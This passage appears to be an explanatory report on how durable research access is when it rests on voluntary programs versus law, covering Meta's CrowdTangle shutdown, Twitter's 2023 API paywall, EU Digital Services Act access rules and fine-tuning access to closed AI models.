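# How long voluntary research access lasts compared with access required by law, and what this means for fine-tuning programs at AI developers

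## What makes research access voluntary or required by law?

Research access is the permission and the technical means for outsiders to study data or a system that someone else controls. A political scientist tracing how a false story spread needs posts that a social media company stores. An economist studying wages may need individual survey answers that a government agency keeps confidential. An AI safety researcher may need to retrain a company's model and see how its behavior changes. In each case, the holder of the data or system has to grant access and maintain it until the work is finished, which can take years.

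Meta's CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, and Twitter's free data service existed because the companies chose to offer them. Access to confidential US census records, and to platform data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, is based on statute, but a statute may only allow access without requiring it.

### Platform data, census records and AI models

Researchers usually get platform data through an application programming interface (API). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an API as a set of rules and protocols that lets software applications communicate. A researcher writes a short program that requests, for example, every public post from March containing a certain word. The company's server checks the researcher's credentials and returns the posts in a form ready for analysis. The company decides what data a program may request, how much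 it may request each month and at what price.

The Census Bureau considers proposals from qualified social science researchers. Those it approves must go to secure sites, called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, to work with restricted-use data, which are confidential government records subject to security rules.

Research on an AI model examines a system rather than a set of records. The model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behavior. For instance, a researcher might fine-tune a model on a few thousand samples of insecure code, then test whether its answers on unrelated subjects get worse.

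A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Outsiders can use it only through the developer's services, such as a chatbot or an API. To fine-tune a closed model, a researcher uploads training examples, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the researcher queries the fine-tuned model without receiving a copy. Many developers let outsiders query a closed model but not fine-tune it.

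Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, run and fine-tune it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such a release as irreversible because the developer can't recall all the copies. A researcher who has downloaded the weights no longer depends on the developer to keep a service running. This doesn't help much if the research is about a particular closed model.

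In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort outside access into levels and put fine-tuning in the deepest, along with access to the model's internal computations. They argue that deeper access can uncover dangerous capabilities that researchers would miss by only asking the model questions. They also acknowledge that outsiders who can fine-tune a model may learn how to get around its safeguards, so developers have a security reason to be careful about who gets this access.

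### Four legal footings

Research access can rest on a voluntary program, a fixed-term contract, a law that permits it or a law that requires it. The table shows what usually applies under each.

| Footing | Who decides on entry | Who can change the terms | Notice owed | What a researcher can do after a refusal or an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary program | The holder | The holder alone | Whatever the holder has promised | Ask the holder to reconsider, or look elsewhere |
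| Fixed-term contract | Both parties, when they sign | Both parties together, unless the contract lets one act alone | Whatever the contract states | Nothing before signing; afterwards, use the contract's remedies or sue for breach |
| Statutory permission ("may") | The holder, within limits that the law sets | The holder for its own practice, the legislature for the law | Whatever the law or the holder's rules require, possibly none | Appeal where a law provides for it, without a right to the data |
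| Statutory mandate ("shall") | An official or the holder, applying conditions in the law | The legislature, with regulators filling in details | Whatever the law requires | Ask for reasons, and turn to the regulator or the courts |

A voluntary program is access that the holder offers by choice and may change or end without breaking any law. The holder can still make promises about it. For example, OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods for deprecation, the announcement that a model or service will shut down on a stated date. Generally available models get at least six months and specialized variants at least three, while preview models may get about two weeks. OpenAI allows itself to move faster if safety or compliance concerns require it. Because OpenAI set these terms itself, it can also change them. In its schedule, OpenAI gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from October 14, 2026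 to January 14, 2027.

Many programs promise less than that. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI models or computing power, six of them run by AI developers. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access would last. Researchers applying to those six cannot tell from the terms whether access will outlast a two-year project.

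A fixed-term contract makes access more secure, at least in principle. Suppose a university pays a company for 24 months of access to a named dataset. If the company ends access after ten months, it has broken the contract, and the university can claim whatever remedy the contract or the courts allow. After the 24 months, the company can decline to renew.

How much such a contract protects depends on its wording. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, a general commercial contract rather than a research one, lets customers use its services during the contract's term and lets OpenAI update them. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement on thirty days' notice. This right does not cover beta or evaluation features. The clause lets a customer who has lost a function leave the contract,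 but it does not require OpenAI to restore the function. A research contract could give more protection by naming the model and the price and barring changes to either.

Whether a statute requires research access or only allows it depends largely on whether the text says "shall" or "may." "Shall" usually indicates a requirement and "may" indicates discretion, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Kingdomware Techs., Inc. v. United States* (2016), a government contracting case.

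A statutory permission is a law that allows an agency or company to give researchers access but does not require it to. For example, section 23(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 13*, the census law, says the Secretary of Commerce "may utilize temporary staff", including employees of private organizations, to assist the Census Bureau if they swear to observe the law's confidentiality limits. Outside researchers get access under this provision, and without it the Bureau could not lawfully show them confidential records. But section 23(c) contains no deadline for a decision, no notice period and no appeal.

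Section 3583 of *Title 44* of the U.S. Code supplies some of what section 23(c) lacks. It requires the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to set up a common procedure for requesting confidential data from federal statistical agencies. The procedure must include criteria, timeframes for prompt decisions, an appeals process and public information about every application. The word "shall" in this law applies to how applications are handled, so an applicant has a right to a decision under stated criteria, but the agency may still reject the project. Section 3582 goes a little further and requires agencies to expand access, though only "to the extent practicable".

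A statutory mandate is a law that requires the holder to give access when stated conditions are met. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, places this duty on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want data that is publicly visible on the platform apply to the company itself, which must give access without undue delay to those who qualify.

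For internal data, a regulator decides who gets access instead of the company. Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the Act in an EU member state. The coordinator for the country where the company is established must approve researchers who meet the conditions, which include independence from commercial interests and a project on systemic risks in the EU, and send the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it may do only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A company that asks for changes must also propose an alternative, and the coordinator rules on the request within another 15 days.

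Researchers also have procedural rights. According to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the coordinator has 80 working days to send the request or explain why it could not, but it can extend this period if it gives reasons and a new date. If the coordinator later concludes that a researcher no longer qualifies, it must hear the researcher before ending the access. Article 40 has no appeal process of its own for rejected applicants, so they would have to rely on the ordinary rules for challenging an official decision.

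Even access required by law is temporary. Each request covers a set period, and a researcher who wants more time must file a new application, as Coimisiún na Meán explains. Adding a colleague or reusing the data in another project also requires a new application.

### Five measures of durability

Durability is how long access stays usable, which is a stricter test than whether a program still has a web page. It has five parts:

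- Existence: whether an approved researcher can use the access at all.
- Scope: what the researcher can reach and how much of it, such as which years of posts, which AI models or how many requests a month.
- Price: what the holder charges for the amount that a real study needs.
- Eligibility: who may apply, by profession, type of institution, country or past use.
- Data quality: whether the material is complete, accurate and documented, and whether it stays comparable over time.

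It is hard to tell whether research access exists, because a provider could count seats as access once it has awarded them, even if the research is on hold. Lavinda describes this situation at a US university, where a provider had awarded a research team a 25-seat AI workspace. University policy required a review even for free tools. The researcher requested one and received an automated ticket, but eighteen days later there was no decision and the team's planned work was still on hold. This is a single case, reported by the researcher who made the request, and it covers less than three weeks.

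For fine-tuning, data quality has to cover the model too. If a developer replaces a model with a newer version, a second team can't repeat the first team's experiment on the same model, however good the new version is. Charnock and colleagues likewise argue that independent replication of safety tests requires sustained access to the same model after newer ones are released.

In a hypothetical case, a photo-sharing company opens a research program and changes it several times over the next three years. The program still exists in name but fails in every other respect.

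| Measure | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open | Open |
| Scope | All public posts since the company's launch, up to 10 million a month | Posts from the last 30 days, up to 100,000 a month |
| Price | Free | $2,000 a month |
| Eligibility | Universities, nonprofits and journalists in any country | Universities in one country |
| Data quality | Complete records with exact view counts | One post in five missing, view counts rounded |

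In year 1, a team that needs five million posts from an election campaign can collect them within a month at no cost. In year 4, the same collection would take 50 months and cost $100,000. It would also fail, because nearly all the posts would pass out of the 30-day window before the team got to them. A nonprofit could not even apply, although the company could still truthfully say that it runs a research program.

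The five measures do not add up to a single score, because their importance varies between researchers. A doctoral student may give up because of the price, while a well-funded laboratory may pay it and then find that missing posts make its estimates unusable.

### Withdrawal and narrowing

In a sudden withdrawal, the holder ends access for everyone at once, with little or no time to finish work in progress. In a gradual narrowing, the program continues, but its scope, price, eligibility or data quality gets worse in steps. The photo-sharing company narrowed its program. If it had suddenly switched off the API in year 2, that would have been a withdrawal. A holder can also narrow access and then withdraw it, for example by turning away newcomers, then occasional users, and finally everyone.

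Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) describe both patterns in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, which compares the terms of service of five AI providers. They write of a "post-API" world in which companies have reduced researchers' access, begun to charge for it or removed it, but they present this as background and did not measure it. They also point out that providers update their terms at irregular intervals, so researchers may not know about a change that affects their work.

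Withdrawal is easy to see because it has a date and affects every user, and under a mandate it would be a plain breach. Narrowing is harder to prove and to contest. A researcher who already has an account may not notice that newcomers can no longer get one, and missing posts can be mistaken for a drop in activity unless somebody has an independent count. The legal position is also less clear, since a company that supplies slow or incomplete data can maintain that it is giving access, and a regulator then has to show that this access falls short of the legal requirement.

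## How did Meta's CrowdTangle come to an end?

CrowdTangle was a free tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook broke up the tool's team in April 2021, renamed itself Meta that October, and closed the tool on August 14, 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more posts, but for-profit newsrooms can't use it, and most of the data stays on controlled servers.

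### What CrowdTangle showed

CrowdTangle users could search public posts and see how many reactions, comments and shares each one received. In 2020 the tool covered more than 6 million Facebook pages and groups, according to *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), a study of pandemic misinformation on Twitter and Facebook. These included every page or group with at least 100,000 followers or members, plus smaller ones that users had asked to have added. Low-credibility pages might have been over-represented as a result of these requests, because misinformation researchers wanted to track them.

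CrowdTangle measured engagement, meaning how often people reacted to a post, but not reach, the number of people who saw it. Its help pages told users not to claim that a post had reached a certain number of people. It did not cover private posts or profiles.

Researchers could easily export data from CrowdTangle. For *Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (2024), researchers took a list of news outlets and downloaded the entire history of each outlet's Facebook page as a table. They could analyze it on their own computers with any software.

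Academics, newsrooms and election observers used CrowdTangle. Brandy Zadrozny, an NBC News reporter, told Columbia Journalism Review in 2021 that she used it nearly every day, for stories on topics including militia organizing and health misinformation.

### The dispute inside Facebook

Facebook bought CrowdTangle in November 2016 and promoted it to publishers as a way to find popular stories and measure how their own posts did. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, began using it to tweet a daily list of the ten most engaged-with links from US Facebook pages. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro usually dominated the list.

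Facebook executives objected that reach was the better measure of popularity, but only Facebook had most of the reach data. According to Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, Roose reported that executives checked his lists and found them accurate. Some then proposed adding reach figures to CrowdTangle. Brandon Silverman, its co-founder and chief executive, replied that his team had already tested this and that false and misleading stories rose to the top of those lists too.

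Other executives wanted the company to publish selected reports instead of giving outsiders a tool to run their own searches, and they won. Brian Boland, a vice president who oversaw CrowdTangle and argued for openness, left in November 2020. *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) reported that in April 2021 Silverman told dozens of employees that Facebook was moving CrowdTangle under its integrity team and sending some of them to other divisions. Silverman lost day-to-day control and left the company that year.

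Roose had seen internal communications and spoken to more than a dozen current and former employees, according to Columbia Journalism Review. His reporting is good evidence that bad publicity contributed to the breakup, although Boland, who spoke to him on the record, had been on the losing side of the argument.

### The notice and the shutdown

Facebook also stopped admitting new CrowdTangle users in 2021, according to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API*, a review by researchers who had tested the replacement. Existing users could keep using it for another three years.

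On March 14, 2024, Meta told CrowdTangle users that the tool would close in five months. In its FAQ, CrowdTangle said users could download historical data until the last day but could no longer add colleagues to their accounts. CrowdTangle access did not carry over to Meta's Content Library, so academics had to apply from scratch. In *A window into Facebook closes* (2024), Ulrike Klinger, a scholar of digital democracy, told Nieman Lab that Meta's emails gave hardly any guidance on what to do next.

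The closing date fell less than three months before the US presidential election. In March, the Mozilla Foundation and several dozen other signatories asked Meta to keep the tool running until January 2025. In May, dozens of groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a similar request (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*). On August 13, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Meta about researcher access. Meta closed CrowdTangle the next day as planned.

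The European Commission had more power than the letter writers because it enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. On April 30, 2024, it opened formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram, partly over concern that Meta was retiring CrowdTangle "without an adequate replacement" before the European Parliament elections (announcement republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles). On August 16, two days after the shutdown, the Commission asked Meta how it was meeting its duty to give researchers public data and what it planned for election monitoring. The questions covered the Library's eligibility rules, application process, data and functions (Kroet, 2024). Meta had until September 6 to answer, according to Belga News Agency. Neither the proceedings nor the request required Meta to bring CrowdTangle back.

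### Meta's reasons and the critics' account

Meta said that closing CrowdTangle would let it focus on the Content Library, which it had designed to meet "new regulatory requirements" on data sharing and its own privacy and security standards. A spokesperson also told Nieman Lab that misinformation research based on CrowdTangle may have caused confusion because the tool was not designed to measure reach. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said CrowdTangle "was built for a wholly different purpose", Engadget reported.

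Critics thought Meta was getting rid of a tool that had embarrassed it. Silverman called the timing "incredibly irresponsible".

Meta's argument about reach has some merit. The Library gives view counts for posts with more than 100 views, so researchers can now study how often a post appeared on screens as well as how people reacted to it. The regulatory argument is weaker because, although the Digital Services Act explains why Meta built the Library, it does not stop a company from keeping a second, more open tool. Meta may not have wanted to pay for two systems, or to keep one that let users download data in bulk.

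The critics' best evidence is about 2021, so it doesn't establish why Meta closed the tool in 2024. According to Nieman Lab, Meta reportedly waited until it believed it could satisfy the Act's data-sharing rules. If so, the Act may have delayed CrowdTangle's closure and then made it easier.

### CrowdTangle compared with the Content Library

The table uses the five measures of durability, with separate rows for export and the place of analysis.

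| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Closed August 14, 2024 | Open to approved researchers |
| Scope | Large public pages and groups, verified profiles, smaller pages on request | Public pages, groups and events of any size, profiles with at least 100 followers, comments |
| Export | Whole page histories as tables | Posts from larger accounts only, up to 500,000 results a week |
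| Place of analysis | The user's own computer | Secure servers for everything that is not downloadable |
| Price | Free | Free on Meta's servers, $371 a month plus a $1,000 setup fee at the University of Michigan |
| Eligibility | Newsrooms, academics and nonprofits, until sign-ups closed | Academic and nonprofit research institutions |
| Data quality | Engagement updated in real time, no general reach data | View counts refreshed daily to weekly, new accounts missing for up to four days |

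Coverage has improved. Meta lowered the follower threshold for personal Instagram accounts from 50,000 in January 2024 to 25,000 that April, 1,000 in November 2024 and 100 in November 2025, according to its changelog. It has also added Marketplace listings, fundraisers and, in March 2026, Facebook channels.

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) measured how much of one Instagram feed came from accounts above these thresholds. They set up a test account that mostly interacted with political content and recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page recommended to it between July 16 and November 6, 2024. Of these posts, 50.65% came from accounts above the 25,000-follower threshold, 88.55% from accounts above 1,000 and 97.53% from accounts above 100.

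These percentages come from a single account during one election. They are also based on follower count alone, whereas Meta's threshold for viewing posts applies only to personal accounts, and researchers can view posts from business and creator accounts of any size. The real loss may therefore have been smaller. But the 25,000-follower threshold for downloads still applies to all three types of account unless they are verified, so a researcher today could download only about half of such a feed, plus any posts from smaller verified accounts.

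Bekavac and Mayer compared the Library with what a user's browser receives, so their results don't show whether CrowdTangle would have done better. They found that for one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, while the Library's API returned 100 and its web interface 14. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields recorded content warnings and fact-checks.

Exporting data is much more restricted than it was under CrowdTangle. Meta lets approved researchers download up to ten files a day, each with up to 100,000 results, but no more than 500,000 results a week. The posts must come from verified accounts, Facebook pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers, or profiles and Instagram accounts with at least 25,000 followers.

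For everything else, researchers have to work in a clean room, a secure computing environment where they can run code on the data but can't take the raw data out. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* compares the two they can choose from. Meta's own clean room is free but wipes researchers' working files on the first of each month. The University of Michigan's requires researchers to check every 180 days for posts that have disappeared from the Library and remove them. Neither rule applies to approved projects on systemic risks in the EU. The university's Social Media Archive (SOMAR) says it began charging for its clean room on March 1, 2026, so a new team would pay $5,452 for its first twelve months.

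The clean rooms suit some kinds of research much better than others. In *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments*, Bruns and Vodden (2026) write from experience that users need to program in Python or R, usually can't export even a small sample of posts to code by hand, and can't combine the data with data from another platform's clean room. They also say the monthly deletion severely obstructs long-term studies. In conference notes from July 2026, Bruns calls the setup a kind of hostile architecture, but he also credits Meta with a much easier login and describes the Library's staff as responsive, though limited in what they can change.

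The Library's interface now has trend graphs and dashboards for chosen accounts and keywords, so some earlier complaints are out of date. In its open letter of May 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected that the interface could not follow accounts over time or show trends for a keyword.

Eligibility is still the biggest difference. Meta accepts applicants from nonprofit universities and from nonprofit institutions whose main work is scientific or public interest research. A reporter at a commercial newspaper can't apply in that role. Meta suggested that commercial news organizations use its business analytics and paid tools from other companies. CASD, a French data center, has reviewed applications since December 2025. Its review takes two to three weeks, and Meta's processing typically takes another two to three.

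*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) summarizes a May 2024 survey of CrowdTangle users by a coalition of independent researchers. Of 36 respondents from 34 organizations, 32 expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied to the Meta Content Library, and four had been admitted. The survey was small and came three months before the shutdown, so it is better evidence of users' fears than of the shutdown's actual effects.

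### Withdrawal or replacement?

For commercial newsrooms, this was a withdrawal of access, because they lost a free tool and improvements to the Library don't help them as long as they can't apply.

It was a late and incomplete replacement for academics. Bruns and Vodden report that approved applicants got full access in November 2024, three months after CrowdTangle closed. Some researchers, including the four in the survey, got access sooner, but many had limited access to Meta's data in the last months of the US campaign. A team that can program and mainly needs statistics on public posts may now be better off than it was with CrowdTangle, but one that reads and codes posts by hand, or follows the same politicians across several platforms, is probably worse off.

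One Canadian team of the second kind lost its ability to collect Facebook posts. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes the team's system for collecting posts by politicians and news outlets from several platforms. Its Facebook data begin in early 2022 and stop on August 14, 2024. The team wrote its own collection software for Instagram, but doing the same for Facebook was technically harder, and no alternative was ready in time. The Library didn't solve the problem because its clean room was not directly compatible with the team's system.

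The Meta Content Library has firmer legal support than CrowdTangle had, at least in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires Meta to give qualifying researchers some form of access to public data. This duty doesn't guarantee good access, and in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of it. The Act covers research on risks in the EU, so a team studying only US politics would probably have no claim under it and would still depend on Meta offering the Library voluntarily.

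Even approved users have to update their code when Meta changes the Library's API. On November 10, 2025, Meta announced that version 4.0 would end on December 10, and it changed the web addresses for queries at the same time. Researchers had a month to adapt. Meta also says it does not guarantee uninterrupted use of the data.

### Three years of warning signs

CrowdTangle lasted 40 months after Facebook broke up its team. In 2021, Zadrozny expected the company to close it "any day now", but it stayed open for about three more years. Many researchers would have been wrong to give up on the tool at that point. The Canadian project started collecting Facebook data after the breakup and still got about two and a half years of it.

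However, the breakup and the end of sign-ups were good reasons to prepare. A research team could have downloaded the data it needed and tested another way of collecting posts well before March 2024, when Meta announced the shutdown date. Five months' notice is enough to save an archive, but it is short for rebuilding a collection system and applying for new access.

CrowdTangle is only one case, so we can't infer from it how often such signs are followed by a closure. A pause in applications may be temporary and doesn't necessarily mean that a program is ending. Meta announced one, starting December 19, 2025, for its Ad Targeting dataset, a separate research resource. If the Content Library ever showed similar signs, its users would have fewer ways to prepare, because they can't take most of the raw data with them.

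## What did research lose when Twitter began charging for its data?

In 2023 Twitter, now X, replaced free research access to its posts with plans that cost up to $210,000 a month. A team that had been collecting 10 million posts a month for free would have had to pay about half a million dollars a year to continue. Researchers canceled or suspended dozens of projects. The number of published studies using Twitter data stopped growing in 2023 and fell in 2024, although the prices may not be the only reason.

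### What researchers had before 2023

Twitter launched its first API in September 2006, six months after the site itself, and most uses were free. *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025) describes the channels that researchers had to combine. One returned a user's latest 3,200 posts, and another searched roughly the past week. A third streamed new posts matching chosen keywords as people published them, up to 1% of all posts on the platform. If posts on a topic exceeded this limit, researchers got only a sample. The stream also didn't include posts published before they connected to it.

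Researchers who needed more data could buy the Decahose, a live random sample of 10% of all posts, which came to roughly a billion posts a month by March 2023. Some contracts cost as little as a couple of hundred dollars a month, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Demands Academics Who Won't Pay $42k/Month Delete Any Twitter Data* (2023).

Twitter did not offer researchers its best free access until January 26, 2021, when it opened an academic track. Tornes (2021) announced the track on the company's blog in *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API*, writing that Twitter was "committed to continued support for academic researchers in the future". Academics could now search every public post back to the start of the platform, which only paying customers had been able to do. They could collect 10 million posts a month, 20 times the standard allowance. Twitter checked each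 application by hand and admitted master's students, doctoral candidates, postdocs, faculty and research staff at academic institutions, for noncommercial work only. Nonprofits, undergraduates and independent researchers were limited to the standard track.

The academic track also returned almost complete sets of posts for a wide variety of search terms, as Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues found in *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022). It could not return posts that users or Twitter had since deleted, which Bastos puts at more than 15% of all posts published.

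### From the sale to the cutoff

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion and began cutting staff, including people who worked on the research tools. A former employee told Reuters that the company ended free academic access because it urgently needed to raise revenue and reduce costs.

On February 2, 2023, Twitter announced that free API access would end on February 9. On February 8 it postponed the change and promised a new form of free access, and on February 17 it postponed the change again without giving a date. In early March a Twitter representative sent prospective academic customers a price list, which WIRED made public in *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (2023). The smallest Enterprise package provided 50 million posts a month for $42,000.

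In a March 17 letter, three members of Congress asked Musk whether academics who already had access to Twitter's data would keep equivalent access. They also pointed out that Twitter had signed a European code of practice promising researchers wider access to data (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2023). The code was voluntary, and the letter could not compel Twitter to do anything.

Twitter published its new plans on March 29. The free plan let software publish posts but not read them. A Basic plan cost $100 a month and let software read 10,000 posts, and Enterprise packages ran from $42,000 to $210,000. Twitter offered no academic plan, though it said it was "looking at new ways to continue serving" academia. It later added a Pro plan for $5,000 a month.

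Free access ended at different times for different users, and nobody outside the company knew in advance when it would stop. By the end of May, Twitter was cutting off users who didn't pay, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023). A group at the University of Southern California lost its access in late June. A Brazilian team could collect posts until July 24, according to *The Interfaces Twitter Elections Dataset*, but it had not finished gathering reposts from the 2022 presidential election.

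Academics had about five months between the first announcement and the end of their access, as CrowdTangle's users later did, but they had no firm date to plan around. Twitter first gave them a week, then extended the deadline by a few days, and then stopped giving a date.

In May, Twitter also told Decahose researchers who would not sign a new contract to "expunge all Twitter data stored and cached" in their systems by the end of the month, according to Techdirt, citing the British newspaper *i*. Researchers who complied would have lost not only future data but also the stored data they needed to check published results. It is unclear how many complied.

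### One year of the old volume at the new prices

The table shows what ten million posts a month, or 120 million a year, would have cost under each plan. The Basic and Pro figures assume that one team could hold many subscriptions at once, which Twitter may not have allowed.

| Plan | Price and monthly volume | Cost of 120 million posts over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Academic track, 2021–2023 | Free, 10 million posts | $0 |
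| Basic, 2023 | $100 for 10,000 posts | $1.2 million (1,000 subscriptions) |
| Pro, 2023 | $5,000 for 1 million posts | $600,000 (10 subscriptions) |
| Smallest Enterprise package, 2023 | $42,000 for 50 million posts | $504,000 |

The Enterprise package was the cheapest way to run a year-long collection, although the team would have paid for five times as many posts as it needed. A team that wanted only old posts might have gathered all 120 million in three months for $126,000, if Twitter had agreed to such a short contract and included the archive.

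Many projects used fewer posts than the maximum of ten million a month. *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) cites one urban study that used 11 million posts in total and another that used 275 million. Collecting the 11 million posts through a single Pro subscription would have taken 11 months and cost $55,000.

Nieman Lab wrote that academics could collect 100 million posts a month for free, but Twitter's launch post and Reuters both give 10 million. The higher figure probably refers to the free 1% stream, which would have carried about a tenth of the Decahose's billion posts a month.

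The price rise was far steeper for Decahose users. The most expensive Enterprise package offered 80% fewer posts than the Decahose at about 400 times the price, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that campaigns for researchers' access to platform data.

### Surveys of lost projects

Researchers who answered a questionnaire from the Coalition listed more than 250 projects that Twitter's new prices would put at risk. The Coalition reported this in an open letter of April 3, 2023, which Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes* (2023) reprinted. The letter also said that at least 76 long-term efforts would end, including dashboards and software that other people relied on. It does not say how many researchers answered, and these were predictions made before most researchers had lost access. They show that many researchers expected serious harm, but not how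 much harm followed.

In September 2023 the Coalition ran a second survey at the request of Reuters, which published the results in *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears* (2023). The 167 respondents described 151 projects, of which 104, or about two-thirds, had been disrupted: 30 were canceled, 47 had stalled and 27 had switched to another platform. The other 47 were continuing, some without a good supply of new data.

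Most respondents who canceled or paused a study blamed the API changes. But 104 of the 167 respondents said they were concerned about legal action against themselves (the match with the number of disrupted projects is a coincidence). In July 2023, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about the platform. Some of the disruption might therefore have happened even if the data had stayed free.

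The Coalition emailed the survey to its own members and to several academic mailing lists. Reuters reports no response rate, and people who had lost a project had more reason to answer than others, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to Twitter research as a whole. The count of 104 projects is better treated as a minimum, since researchers who never saw the survey may also have lost projects.

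Survey respondents planned to move to other platforms. Reddit was by far the most popular choice, followed by TikTok and YouTube, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with one of the researchers behind the survey. Bruns calls the wider spread of platforms "not entirely unwelcome" in *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (2024), his notes from a conference talk on the survey, because scholars had studied Twitter more than its use among ordinary people perhaps warranted. But he adds that researchers still mostly go where they can get data. Scholars can't use Reddit data to learn how politicians behave on X.

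The surveys also miss projects that survived in a weaker form. *Wellness Influencer Responses to COVID-19 Vaccines on Social Media* was designed to find influencers by mapping who followed whom. After the API closed, the researchers had only Decahose data, a 10% sample of posts with no follower lists. They rebuilt the network from reposts instead, so they could see only the connections that appeared in that sample. They had also planned to use Botometer, an Indiana University tool that estimated whether a Twitter account was automated. Botometer stopped working because it needed the API too, so the closure also damaged studies whose authors may never have used the API themselves.

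### What happened to the number of publications

The broadest measure of the loss comes from *RIP Twitter API* (2024), for which Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues searched eight databases for studies that used Twitter data. The best-known figures are still those from the first version, dated April 2024, which reported 27,453 studies since 2006 and 13% fewer in 2023 than in 2022. The October 2025 revision changed nearly all of these numbers.

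| | April 2024 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2006–2023 | 2006–2024 |
| Studies | 27,453 | 33,306 |
| Citations | 1,303,142 | 610,738 |
| Change in 2023 | −13% | +0.6% |
| Change in 2024 | Not covered | −13% |

The citation total fell by more than half because the first version made an error in extracting citations. The 13% drop now appears in 2024 instead of 2023. A likely reason is that databases take months to list new papers, so a search in early 2024 would have missed many from late 2023. If so, the 2024 drop may also shrink once the databases catch up.

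The later date makes more sense in any case, because a paper published in 2023 usually uses data from 2022 or earlier, when access was free. Even in 2024, many researchers were still analyzing older data. The full effect should therefore appear from 2025 onward, which the revised study does not cover.

The number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year before the paywall, according to the revised version of *RIP Twitter API*. At that rate, 2024 would have had 56% more studies than 2022, but it had about 12% fewer. The prices alone don't explain the whole gap, because the median includes the early years, when small numbers could easily grow fast, and no field keeps growing at that rate forever.

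The search was also imprecise. Murtfeldt and colleagues looked for papers with the word "Twitter" close to words such as "data" or "API". When they checked samples by hand, 80% to 97% of the papers were relevant, depending on the database. The irrelevant papers affect the total, but they affect the trend much less if their share stayed about the same from year to year.

Interest in Twitter may already have been declining when it began charging for its data. Smith and colleagues examined 1,409 urban research papers that used social media data and found that Twitter's share began to fall in 2022, before anyone had to pay. They consider the causes unclear and mention both waning interest in the platform and reduced access. Urban research is a small field, but the finding suggests that some of the decline would have happened without the charges. The surveys are stronger evidence that the prices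 stopped particular projects, because the researchers surveyed gave the reason themselves.

### Prices and terms in 2026

X has changed its prices several times since 2023. TweetScout, which sells an alternative to X's API, reports in its timeline *Why the X (Twitter) API Is So Expensive* that the price of the Basic plan doubled to $200 a month in 2024. In February 2026 X made pay-per-use the default, at $0.005 for each post a customer reads. It has since retired Basic and begun moving Pro subscribers to the new system.

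Pay-per-use pricing helps small studies, since a student can now buy 10,000 posts for $50 without a subscription. The pricing changes little for large studies, because X caps pay-per-use at 3 million posts a month, less than a third of the old academic allowance. Reaching the cap every month would cost $180,000 a year. Anyone who needs more has to negotiate an Enterprise contract. Blotato, a social media software company, still lists the reported price of these contracts as $42,000 a month and up.

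X's pricing page has no academic plan. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) compares successive versions of X's developer terms. The April 2026 version describes self-serve access as intended for hobbyists, commercial prototyping, early development and applications with few users, a list that does not mention research.

The prices also affect older work. Twitter's rules barred researchers from sharing complete datasets, so they published post IDs, and other teams used the API to retrieve the text. At the 2026 rate, retrieving 10 million posts this way would cost $50,000, and the cap would spread the work over four months.

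Researchers who study systemic risks in the EU don't have to rely on these plans alone. The Digital Services Act gives them a legal claim to X's public data, and the European Commission has fined X partly for failing to honor that claim.

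## Why do companies end voluntary access, and when does it last?

Companies tend to end voluntary access when its drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits, and past promises rarely stop them. They have closed or narrowed research access because of privacy scandals, the market for AI training data and a change of owner. But YouTube's researcher program and a clinical trial project at Yale have lasted for years. Nobody appears to have counted all such programs, so researchers can't use the well-known closures to estimate how likely another is.

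### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when someone would gain from making a promise but can't bind themselves to keep it. It can affect a research program even if its founders are sincere.

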